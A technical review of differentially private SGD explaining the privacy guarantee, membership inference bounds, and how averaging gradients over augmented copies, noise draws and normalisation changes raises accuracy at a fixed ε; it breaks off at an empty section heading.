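# Raising the accuracy of DP-SGD at a fixed privacy guarantee: data augmentation and related techniques

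## How DP-SGD works and what determines its privacy guarantee

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is a method for training neural networks with a provable limit on how much the finished model reveals about any single training example. Unlike ordinary training, it caps each example's influence on each update and adds random noise to the update. Earlier researchers had applied the idea to simpler models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) adapted it to deep networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, and their version is still the usual one. The protection lowers accuracy, often substantially. Much of the later research has tried to recover accuracy at the same stated guarantee, for instance by averaging gradients over several altered copies of each training image.

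Such a guarantee is needed because networks retain traces of their training data. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites two attacks, one that recovered passages of training text from a large language model and another that reconstructed training images from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

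### What ε and δ bound

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised algorithm, not of a particular model. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra example. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The output of DP-SGD is the vector of trained weights, so the inequality compares two training runs, one with a given patient's scan in the data and one without it. It requires that no outcome be much more likely in one run than in the other.

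The number ε limits how much the probability of any output can change when one example is added to or removed from the data. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data, and the model is useless. At ε = 1 the probabilities with and without the example can differ by a factor of about 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of nearly 3,000. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives that if δ is zero and an attacker starts at even odds on whether an example was in the data, seeing the model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). This limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. For comparison, Cyffers (2025) notes in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that an old survey technique has ε = log 3, or about 1.1. A respondent facing a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second toss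 decide the answer, so the recorded answer is true three times in four.

The number δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. In the worst case, an algorithm could use that allowance to expose each record outright with probability δ, which means δn exposures on average in a dataset of n records. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) therefore repeats the advice to keep δ far below 1/n. The usual choice for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, is δ = 10⁻⁵. This gives δn = 0.5, so δ is only half of 1/n. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not lead to this worst case, because a somewhat looser limit still holds where the e^ε limit breaks.

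Some authors define neighbouring datasets by replacing one example instead of adding or removing it. At the same ε, the guarantee under replacement is roughly twice as strong, so two published values of ε are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

The guarantee directly limits membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes this attack as the most general form of data leakage. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so most such attacks compute a score from the model's loss on the example and infer membership when the score passes a threshold. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) built the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which tests whether the score is more typical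 of models trained with the example or without it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is still regarded as the best attack for someone who sees only a model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues also argued for judging attacks by the share of members they identify (the true-positive rate, TPR) while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members (the false-positive rate, FPR), because average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Differential privacy limits the TPR at any given FPR. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, state the limit as TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. At an FPR of 0.1% and ε = 1, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of the members. Once ε passes 6.9, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing at that FPR. In DeepMind's summary of their work,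 De and colleagues call ε = 8 a standard setting for machine learning. At that setting the formal limit rules out almost nothing, and only experiments can show how much a model leaks.

### One training step

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeats the same step many thousands of times. It draws a batch of examples, averages the gradient of the loss (the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest) over the batch, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A DP-SGD step runs as follows.

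1. The algorithm puts each of the N training examples into the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The batch then holds B = qN examples on average.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example i in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. A gradient longer than the clipping norm C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one passes through unchanged.
4. It sums the clipped gradients.
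5. It adds an independent Gaussian random number to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by B, multiplies it by the learning rate η, and subtracts it from the weights.

In one line, with ξ for a vector of independent standard normal draws:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + σC·ξ ]

Clipping bounds the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the quantity to which the algorithm adds noise. A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so one unusual example could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping limits each gradient's length to C, so adding or removing an example changes the sum by a vector of length at most C, and noise proportional to C is enough to mask the change. Many engineers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, but they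 usually clip once, after averaging. Abadi and colleagues have to clip each example's gradient before averaging because the privacy guarantee applies to each example.

DP-SGD is slower than ordinary training because it needs each example's gradient, while standard software computes only the batch's total. The slowdown has shrunk with newer software. In *JAX-Privacy*, a description of Google's library for private training, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) measured private training at between 41% and 100% of the speed of ordinary training, depending on the network. Opacus, the corresponding PyTorch library, was in some cases more than ten times slower than non-private training.

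### How the accountant arrives at ε

A single noisy step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps, and their privacy losses add up. The privacy accountant calculates the total using two general properties of differential privacy. Composition means that several private computations on the same data are still private when taken together, with a larger ε that can be calculated. Post-processing means that further computation on a private output does not increase ε, as long as it does not use the data again. Each training step computes the new weights from only the old weights and the noisy gradient, so the accountant needs to include only the privacy loss from the gradients.

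Random sampling reduces each step's ε roughly in proportion to the sampling probability q, because an example that enters only one batch in a hundred is absent from most steps. Crude composition rules still overstate the total ε. Abadi and colleagues therefore tracked the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome with and without the example. The logarithms of that distribution's exponential moments add from step to step, and a tail bound converts the sum into ε at a chosen δ. With q = 0.01, noise multiplier σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps (a hundred passes over the data), the best earlier composition theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their method gave 1.26. They also proved that, within a certain range, a noise multiplier proportional to q·√(T·log(1/δ))/ε is sufficient, where T is the number of steps. Doubling the number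 of steps at the same ε therefore calls for about 1.4 times the noise.

Tighter accounting lowered ε from 9.34 to 1.26 without changing the model. Erlingsson and colleagues give another example, a simple classifier trained on shopping records with a noise multiplier of 1.06. Simple composition gave an ε of 8,421 for this classifier, and a modern analysis gave 10. The model was the same in both cases, and a membership attack identified 7.8% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. McKenna and colleagues are right that tighter accounting gives "free" accuracy, since the trainer can add less noise and report the same ε, but the model trained with less noise does leak more. Two accuracies reported at ε = 8 are therefore comparable only if the same kind of accountant computed both ε values.

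### Why accuracy falls

Clipping, noise and the limit on the number of steps all reduce accuracy, and the total loss can be very large. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, Cyffers puts the best non-private accuracy at around 90% and the accuracy of a model trained entirely with differential privacy at 39.2%, with ε = 8.

Clipping biases the gradient. Suppose that three examples give gradients of +6, −1 and −1 for one weight, so their average is positive. Clipping with C = 1 shrinks the first gradient to +1, which makes the average negative and moves the weight in the wrong direction. De and colleagues point out that the clipped average is not, in general, the gradient of any function, so DP-SGD does not strictly minimise the loss or any other function.

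The noise can be much larger than the signal that remains after clipping. DP-SGD adds noise to every coordinate, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights and σ = 1, the noise vector is about 1,000C long, whereas the sum of 256 clipped gradients is at most 256C long, even if they all point the same way. This reasoning led many researchers to prefer small networks for private training, but De and colleagues later showed that this preference was mistaken at moderate and large privacy budgets.

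The choice of C is a tradeoff between bias and noise. A large C leaves the gradients intact, but the noise grows with C and overwhelms them. A small C reduces the noise but biases the average. Once C is below the length of the shortest gradient, lowering it further has no effect if the learning rate is raised to compensate, because every gradient is already clipped to length C, so signal and noise shrink together. Several groups have found that a wide range of small values works about equally well, and De and colleagues infer from this that reducing noise probably matters more than reducing bias.

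The privacy budget also stops training early, whereas an ordinary run can continue until the loss stops improving. Every DP-SGD step uses some of the budget, so taking more steps within the same budget requires more noise in each. This may reduce accuracy most on hard or rare cases. *INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on unbalanced data, accuracy for the minority group often drops at first and recovers only after many more steps. The budget may run out before that recovery.

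### Which changes leave ε alone

Higher accuracy is poor evidence that a modified procedure is still private. McKenna and colleagues warn that a faulty implementation tends to pass unnoticed precisely because the model trains smoothly and its accuracy improves. The place to look is the accountant's inputs. For a chosen δ these are σ, q and the number of steps. The architecture, the loss function and the images themselves do not enter the calculation, and neither does the value of C, since the noise scales with it. In their place stands a promise that each example contributes to the noisy sum a single vector of length at most C, and that nothing else in the procedure touches the data. (The calculation also presumes independent random batches, where *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) notes that real pipelines typically read fixed-size batches in sequence.)

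A change therefore leaves ε unchanged if it acts within one example before clipping, because the result still has length at most C when it enters the sum. Averaging the gradients of several augmented copies of one image meets this condition, and so does changing the loss. Clipping may, however, also cancel the benefit of the change. Tian and colleagues consider two common remedies for underrepresented groups in a setting where data owners have their own privacy budgets. Multiplying the group's loss doesn't weaken privacy, but it has little effect because clipping undoes it. Oversampling the group can violate its members' guarantee, because their examples then enter more batches than the privacy calculation accounts for.

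This argument requires clipping each example's gradient separately. Some software saves time by averaging the gradients of k different examples and clipping the average. Ponomareva and colleagues show that one extreme example can then flip the average from g to −g, which makes the sensitivity 2C instead of C. After the final division, the noise needs a standard deviation 2k times as large for the same ε. Averaging over copies of a single image avoids this problem because the copies all enter or leave the dataset together.

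Once noise has been added to the gradients, any further computation that does not use the training data again is post-processing and leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. A trainer can therefore use Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts step sizes from running statistics of past gradients, as long as those gradients are the noisy ones. Pruning or rounding the final weights is also post-processing, and so is averaging the weights over the course of training, because the guarantee already covers the release of every intermediate model. An optimiser that computes the loss's second derivatives from the training data uses the data again, so that computation needs noise of its own. The guarantee also does not hold if software saves work by adding noise only to weights with a non-zero gradient, because which gradients are zero depends on the examples in the batch.

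The trainer can also change σ, q and the number of steps, as long as the accountant returns the same ε for the new combination. Using a larger batch with more noise, or fewer steps with less noise, may keep the same privacy guarantee but change the accuracy considerably.

DP-SGD's usual privacy bound does not hold for networks with batch normalisation, a layer that until recently was almost universal in image networks. The layer rescales the values inside the network to zero mean and unit variance, using the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's gradient depends on every other image in the batch. If one image is removed from a batch of 4,096, the sum of clipped gradients normally loses one vector of length at most C, but with batch normalisation the other 4,095 gradients change as well. Each still has length at most C after clipping, so it can move by up to 2C, and the provable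 limit on the total change rises from C to more than 8,000C. The real change is surely far smaller in most cases, but differential privacy needs a bound for the worst case, and *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that the usual one fails once the clipped gradients depend on one another. The layer also stores running averages of the batch statistics for later use, and these would be released with the model without any added noise.

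*On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) keeps batch normalisation but makes it private separately, with its own clipping threshold for the values inside the network. Ponomareva and colleagues mention taking the statistics from public data instead. Computing the statistics privately uses part of the privacy budget, and suitable public data may not exist, so most practitioners replace the layer, and Opacus requires them to. The common substitute is group normalisation, which computes its means and variances from groups of channels within a single image, so it acts entirely before that image's gradient is clipped. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that group normalisation was the most frequent choice among medical studies that specify their normalisation.

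## Averaging gradients over augmented copies of each image

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images while keeping their labels. A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after a horizontal flip or a shift of a few pixels, so one photograph can provide many training examples. Non-private image classifiers depend heavily on data augmentation. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels on every side, crops a random window of the original size and randomly flips it. This produces a new copy each time the image enters a batch.

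De and colleagues found that under DP-SGD, the same method of training on one random copy of each image lowered accuracy on both the training and the validation images, compared with training on the unaltered images. They attribute the drop to variance. Two crops of one image produce different gradients, so the choice of crop adds randomness to every step, and the network needs more steps to reach a given loss. Ordinary training can take those extra steps, but private training has to stop when the privacy budget runs out.

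They solve this by using K randomly augmented copies of an image in the same step and averaging the K gradients before clipping. They call K the augmentation multiplicity. Under DP-SGD, the order of averaging and clipping affects both the privacy guarantee and the strength of the signal. Other researchers had already found several copies per image useful in non-private training, where the order doesn't matter because per-example gradients aren't clipped.

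### Why the average comes before clipping

Let gᵢⱼ be the gradient of the loss on the j-th copy of image i. The DP-SGD update then becomes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ clip( (1/K) · Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ) + σC·ξ ]

where clip stands for the clipping step. (De and colleagues also divide the clipped gradients and the noise by C, which only rescales the learning rate.)

K does not affect ε, because the gradients are averaged within each image before clipping, and q is the rate for sampling images, not copies. This requires that each copy depend only on its own image and on fresh random numbers. Mixup, which blends two training images, does not meet this condition without further changes.

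A trainer could instead treat the K copies as separate examples and clip each one's gradient. One image could then contribute up to K times as much to the sum, so the noise would have to be K times as large for the same ε.

The order of averaging and clipping affects the signal. For example, suppose the clipping norm C is 1 and an image has two augmented copies, with gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4).

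| Order of operations | Image's contribution | Length | Sensitivity | Noise per coordinate | Length ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each, then sum | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 2σ | 0.71/σ |
| Clip each, then average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | σ | 0.71/σ |
| Average, then clip | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | σ | 1/σ |

Clipping first shortens the two gradients to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum has a length of only 1.41, but the noise must be scaled to a sensitivity of 2, because the gradients of two copies could point in the same direction. Dividing the sum by two halves both the signal and the required noise, so their ratio stays the same. Averaging first gives (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5 and is then clipped to (0.6, 0.8), so the image contributes a vector of the maximum allowed length. To get the same signal-to-noise ratio after clipping first, the trainer would have to cut σ by 29%, which would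 raise ε.

The advantage of averaging first depends on how much the copies' gradients differ in direction. If they all point the same way and are all longer than C, the order of clipping and averaging does not affect the ratio. If K gradients longer than C are perpendicular to one another, clipping first gives an average of length C/√K, or C/4 for K = 16. Averaging first gives length C after clipping, provided that the raw average is at least that long. Real copies of a photograph presumably fall between these two cases.

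Averaging first also preserves the direction of the average gradient. The vector (0.6, 0.8) points the same way as the raw average, which is the gradient of the mean loss over the two copies. Clipping first gives both copies equal weight, even though the second has a larger gradient.

Drawing a single random copy per step seems to do harm both by adding variance and by shortening the image's useful contribution. In the same example, the trainer gets (1, 0) on some steps and (0, 1) on others. Over many steps these average to (0.5, 0.5), which is 29% shorter than the contribution could be.

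### The gain on CIFAR-10

De and colleagues measured the effect on a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a standard type of image network, at ε = 8 and a batch size of 4,096. They trained on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 images and kept 5,000 for validation. With K = 16, median validation accuracy over five runs rose from 71.2% to 78.4%. The standard deviation between runs was about one point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the changes in their recipe, only the switch to group normalisation brought a larger gain.

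Augmentation is usually used to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the training images much better than new ones, but reduced overfitting explains only part of the gain here. Accuracy on the training images also rose, from 74.7% to 79.4%, while the gap between training and validation accuracy shrank from 3.5 points to 1.0. Of the 7.2 points gained in validation accuracy, 2.5 came from the narrower gap. The other 4.7 appeared on the training images too, so the network learned more within the same privacy budget. This fits a broader finding by De and colleagues that conventional remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, lowered accuracy in their private runs.

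They then varied K from 2 to 32 on a smaller, 16-layer network. Accuracy rose over the whole range, so the experiment doesn't show at what K the benefit ends.

Averaging also changed which network depth worked best. In a separate experiment, De and colleagues trained networks of 16 to 100 layers with the noise multiplier fixed at 2 and recorded validation accuracy as ε grew to 64, which is too large for meaningful privacy but let them observe the full course of training. Without augmentation, the deeper networks learned more slowly and overtook the 16-layer one only late in the run. With averaging over K = 16 copies, the 40-layer network was already well ahead of the 16-layer one at ε = 8. A single random copy per image did not produce this effect. Deep networks had seemed unsuited to private training partly because they learned too slowly before the privacy budget ran out, and averaging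 over copies reduces this problem.

### Which augmentations help, and why

De and colleagues used only crops and flips. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023), in *TAN Without a Burn*, compared three kinds of augmentation on ImageNet, with K between 1 and 16. To reduce the computation, they ran the search with small batches and proportionally less noise, which imitates the behaviour of a large private run but does not provide its privacy guarantee.

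The first kind was the standard ImageNet crop, which can keep as little as 8% of the image's area and changes its proportions. The second came from SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, and adds colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. The third was much milder and pads the image by 20 pixels, takes a crop near the centre, and adds a random flip and some jitter.

The mild version with K = 8 did best, raising accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points, depending on the batch size, over a baseline that averaged four copies per image. The baseline also used a different kind of augmentation, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. The search included K = 16, so accuracy did not rise steadily with K as it did in De and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. Sander and colleagues conclude that averaging helps most when the alterations are fairly mild. This fits the worked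 example, because heavier distortion makes the copies' gradients differ more, and averaging a few of them is then less reliable.

They also tried augmentation at test time, using the network to classify several augmented copies of each test image and taking a majority vote. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points in the full-size private run. The vote is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but they left it out of their headline result to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

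Sander and colleagues explain the method's success differently. A network soon learns the easy examples, and their gradients then shrink almost to zero. DP-SGD adds the same noise however short the gradients are, so steps in which many images contribute little waste privacy budget. Altered copies of an easy image are harder to classify, so the network can still learn from them. To support this explanation, they plot histograms of the length of each image's gradient, averaged over its copies and before clipping, at several points in training. Without augmentation, a growing number of images have gradients near zero. With SimCLR-style augmentation, the lengths stay much closer together throughout training.

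The histograms are suggestive but not conclusive. They compare no augmentation with the SimCLR recipe rather than with the mild crops that gave the best accuracy, so longer gradients alone do not make a better model. A single random copy should also keep easy images contributing to training, yet it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, so some of the benefit must come from the averaging itself.

The variance explanation also has a problem. Sander and colleagues held the number of steps and the noise in the averaged gradient constant, and found that smaller batches did about as well as large ones on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet. Smaller batches make the gradient more variable, so extra variance is not always harmful. Perhaps augmentation keeps the gradients informative while averaging stops clipping from weakening them, but none of these experiments separates the two effects.

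The benefit also depends on the network. On ImageNet, averaging helped a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, more than it helped the convolutional network, although the transformer remained less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer Wide-ResNet with its normalisation layers in the usual position gained nothing from augmentation.

### The cost in compute

Computation grows in proportion to K because the network has to process every copy. For the 16-layer network at ε = 8, De and colleagues used K = 16, a batch size of 4,096 and 2,468 steps, which works out to about 200 passes over the 50,000 training images and 3,200 gradient computations per image. Their most accurate model, the 40-layer network with K = 32 and a batch size of 16,384, needed about 21,000 gradient computations per image. Elapsed time can grow more slowly than computation if the machine has enough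 spare capacity to process the copies in parallel.

The method is simple to program. The average of K gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, so the software can average the losses over an image's copies, then compute and clip one gradient per image, as in standard DP-SGD.

On large datasets, the computation required limits K. De and colleagues used only four copies when they trained on ImageNet from scratch. According to Sander and colleagues, reproducing that run takes four days on 32 A100 GPUs, while the same hardware can train a strong non-private model in a few hours. They argue that such long runs make it practically impossible to search for good settings at full scale.

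The extra work of augmentation may be less worthwhile for a network already trained on public images. When De and colleagues adapted such a network to ImageNet, they trained only its last layer and used no augmentation. The frozen layers then had to process each image only once, whereas a fresh crop at every step would have meant rerunning the whole network. The saving allowed batches of 262,144 images. A follow-up on adapting pre-trained networks, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023), ranks the four main sources of accuracy, and augmentation is not among them: good signal propagation without batch normalisation, very large batches, a carefully tuned noise multiplier and weight averaging. A pre-trained network has probably learned already that a crop or a flip leaves the object unchanged, so it may have less to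 gain. De and colleagues did, however, use K = 16 when they adapted pre-trained networks to CIFAR-10.

### Averaging over noise in diffusion models

The same idea works for models that generate images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the software adds random noise to a real image and the network tries to recover the original. To generate a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. With x for the image, s for the noise level, n for the noise itself, D for the network and λ for a weight that depends on the noise level, the loss for one example is

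ℓ = λ(s) · ‖D(x + n, s) − x‖²

Ordinary training of a diffusion model draws one noise level and one noise pattern each time an image comes up. The loss varies a great deal between draws, so training runs for very many steps to compensate. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) instead draw K pairs (s, n) of noise level and noise pattern for each image, average the K losses, and clip the gradient of that average. They call this noise multiplicity, and like averaging over augmented copies, it leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged.

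Dockhorn and colleagues prove that the variance of the averaged loss falls as 1/K, the standard result for the mean of K independent draws. Because the proof covers the loss and not the clipped gradient, they also checked the gradients directly. Using one image and a trained model, they redrew the noise 1,000 times for each K and found that the variance of the gradients fell sharply as K grew. Averaging does not change the noise that DP-SGD adds afterwards.

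They tested the effect at ε = 1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. They also trained a convolutional classifier only on generated images and measured its accuracy on real ones.

| K | MNIST: FID | MNIST: accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: FID | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy |
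|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9 | 91.7% | 72.5 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 60.1 | 93.1% | 61.4 | 77.4% |
| 8 | 44.8 | 94.1% | 58.2 | 77.4% |
| 16 | 36.9 | 94.2% | 58.5 | 78.8% |
| 32 | 34.8 | 94.4% | 57.7 | 77.1% |

On MNIST, K = 32 more than halves the FID, and the improvement levels off around there. On Fashion-MNIST, most of the improvement comes from the second draw, after which the classifier's accuracy fluctuates by a point or two. Image quality improves substantially on MNIST and moderately on Fashion-MNIST, while classifier accuracy improves only slightly on both.

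Noise multiplicity averages over draws of random noise, while augmentation multiplicity averages over altered copies of an image. Random noise is already part of a diffusion model's loss, so more draws give a better estimate of the loss that the trainer wants to minimise. Augmentation changes the loss itself, and a diffusion model trained on cropped images will generate cropped images unless the network also receives a description of each alteration, so that the user can later ask for unaltered pictures. Averaging over augmented copies reduces the variance of this altered loss, but the altered loss is noisier to begin with, and it isn't clear how minimising it relates to minimising the original. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because the right label for a cropped horse is still "horse". Noise draws are also available for any kind of data, whereas someone has to design augmentations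 for each kind. A trainer could use both methods together.

Dockhorn and colleagues argue that computation is hardly ever the bottleneck in private training, because the privacy budget limits the number of steps, so each step should be as informative as possible. This fits their main experiments, which used networks with fewer than two million weights and took about a day on eight GPUs for the two MNIST datasets. It holds less well for large datasets. On ImageNet, reduced to 32-by-32 pixels, they could not raise K above 8 or train for longer. Memory was also a constraint, because peak memory use grew with the square of K in the version of Opacus they used.

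### Noisy copies for certified robustness

In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023) average gradients over copies of each image to train a private classifier that also resists adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong prediction. Certified robustness is a guarantee, valid with high probability, that no change smaller than a given radius can alter the prediction for a particular image.

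The usual way to obtain such a guarantee is randomised smoothing. The classifier sees many copies of the test image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in the pixels, and the most frequent answer wins. If the winning class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the certified radius is

r = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.25 and only two classes in contention, a radius of 0.25 requires the winner to take at least 84% of the votes. The method therefore works only if the network classifies noisy images reliably, and a network usually has to see noisy images in training to do that.

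In the simplest version of DP-CERT, Wu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to K copies of each training image, average the gradients of the original and the K noisy copies, and clip the average. Including the original improved the results. Smoothing at test time is post-processing, so the whole procedure needs no special privacy accounting.

The comparison with plain DP-SGD used ε = 3 and s = 0.25. Training on CIFAR-10 started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of 0.25.

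| Dataset | Certified accuracy, DP-SGD | Certified accuracy, noisy copies | Ordinary accuracy, DP-SGD | Ordinary accuracy, noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.3% | 95.7% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2% | 75.8% | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 41.8% | 89.7% | 87.6% |

Certified accuracy rose by 7 to 39 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most about two. On CIFAR-10, even a non-private network trained without noisy images reached only 9.5% certified accuracy, so privacy was not the main cause of the poor starting point. Choosing the copies adversarially or adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions worked about as well as plain Gaussian noise, so Wu and colleagues recommend the simple version for training from scratch.

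Increasing the number of copies hardly changed certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Replacing each image with a single noisy version, which involves no averaging, did nearly as well as using several. Fewer copies also preserved ordinary accuracy better. Wu and colleagues therefore advise using as few as possible, whereas De and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising up to K = 32. The robustness seems to come from training on noisy images. Averaging makes it possible to include several versions of an image without additional privacy loss, but DP-CERT is weak evidence that averaging itself improves a model.

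### Shuffled columns in tabular data

Augmentation is harder for data with no obvious equivalent of a crop or a flip. Sablayrolles, Wang and Karrer (2023), in *Privately generating tabular data using language models*, train a small language model with DP-SGD at ε = 5 to produce synthetic tables. Each row becomes a sentence that lists the columns and their values, and the model learns to predict the values one by one. As augmentation, they shuffle the columns. They also vary the random seed for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, so the copies may differ in which parts of the network are active as well as in column order. They average the gradients over these variants before clipping, as De and colleagues do for images.

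Sablayrolles and colleagues found that shuffling the columns gave a worse negative log-likelihood on held-out rows than a fixed column order on four of five datasets, and an equal one on the fifth. The largest difference was on a table of online shopping sessions, where random order scored 24.3 and fixed order scored 22.9 (lower is better). The comparison did not test averaging, so it doesn't show that averaging fails on tables.

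Sablayrolles and colleagues suspect that a fixed column order lets the model concentrate on a few precise dependencies, such as how income depends on age and occupation, while a random order forces it to learn dependencies in every direction. The original order may also be a natural one for prediction. Reshuffling a row changes which columns the model uses to predict each value, whereas flipping a photograph leaves the classification task unchanged.

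## Normalisation, large batches and weight averaging on CIFAR-10

Averaging over augmented copies is one of five changes that De and colleagues made to private training on CIFAR-10. Together they raised validation accuracy at ε = 8 from 50.8% to 79.7%. The baseline was a 40-layer Wide-ResNet without its batch normalisation layers, trained on unaltered images in batches of 256. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it and gives the median of five runs.

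| Change | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy | Why ε stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.8% | 51.2% | – |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 67.9% | Acts within one image, before clipping |
| Batch size of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% | The accountant recalculates the noise and steps |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 74.7% | Acts before clipping and uses only the weights |
| 16 augmented copies per image | 78.4% | 79.4% | Acts within one image, before clipping |
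| Weight averaging | 79.7% | 81.5% | Post-processing |

De and colleagues retuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier on the validation images, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences between rows. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the techniques were added. Weight standardisation, for example, helped most with large batches, so it would probably have raised accuracy less if it had been added before the larger batch size. The experiment also doesn't show how much accuracy the finished recipe would lose if one part were removed.

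### Group normalisation and weight standardisation

In a network without normalisation, each layer may slightly shrink or enlarge the values passing through it. Over 40 layers these effects compound, and the gradients shrink or grow in the same way. Group normalisation, here with 16 groups of channels, prevents this by rescaling the values throughout the network.

A residual network such as a Wide-ResNet consists of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to their input. De and colleagues call it crucial to place the normalisation layer inside the branch that computes the correction. This keeps the direct path between blocks free of normalisation, so signals and gradients can travel along it through the whole depth of the network.

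Group normalisation accounts for 15.5 of the 28.9 points gained, but the baseline was unusually weak. Few people would train a 40-layer network without normalisation, and the same architecture exceeds 95% in non-private training with its usual batch normalisation. Normalisation also helps other models. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of image classifier at ε = 3 and found that normalisation generally improved them all.

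Weight standardisation normalises the weights instead of the values passing through the network. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the weights that feed one output channel of a convolution, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The network uses

ŵⱼ = (wⱼ − μ) / (s·√n)

in place of wⱼ. The weights 1, 2 and 6, for instance, become about −0.53, −0.27 and 0.80. The standardised weights always have a mean of zero and a total length of one, so the size of the output no longer depends on how large the stored weights have become. This may be useful in DP-SGD, where the noise tends to lengthen the weight vector over time.

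The operation remains part of the network throughout training, and each image's gradient passes through it before clipping. Its gain of 1.2 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of about one point between runs, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other four changes.

### Normalising after the activation

Between convolutions, a Wide-ResNet applies ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero. Most networks normalise before ReLU, but Sander and colleagues tried normalising after it on a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, with a batch size of 4,096, a noise multiplier of 3 and 2,500 steps. De and colleagues used almost exactly the same settings for this architecture at ε = 8.

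Normalising after ReLU gave significantly higher accuracy than the usual order of normalising before it. Augmentation also helped this network only when normalisation came after ReLU. Sander and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated runs that used less compute, with batches of 512. The reordered network reached 74.0% test accuracy even without augmentation.

The idea comes from non-private research suggesting that signals propagate better when normalisation follows the ReLU. One likely reason is that ReLU never outputs a negative number, so if normalisation comes first, the next convolution receives values with a positive mean. Normalising after the ReLU centres them on zero. The change does not weaken the privacy guarantee, since both operations act within one image.

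The finding about augmentation is hard to reconcile with the results of De and colleagues, whose 16-layer Wide-ResNet kept improving as the number of copies rose to 32. The two implementations presumably differ somewhere, perhaps in the layer order. If augmentation does not help a private network, it is therefore worth trying to move the normalisation layers before giving up on augmentation.

### Larger batches and averaged weights

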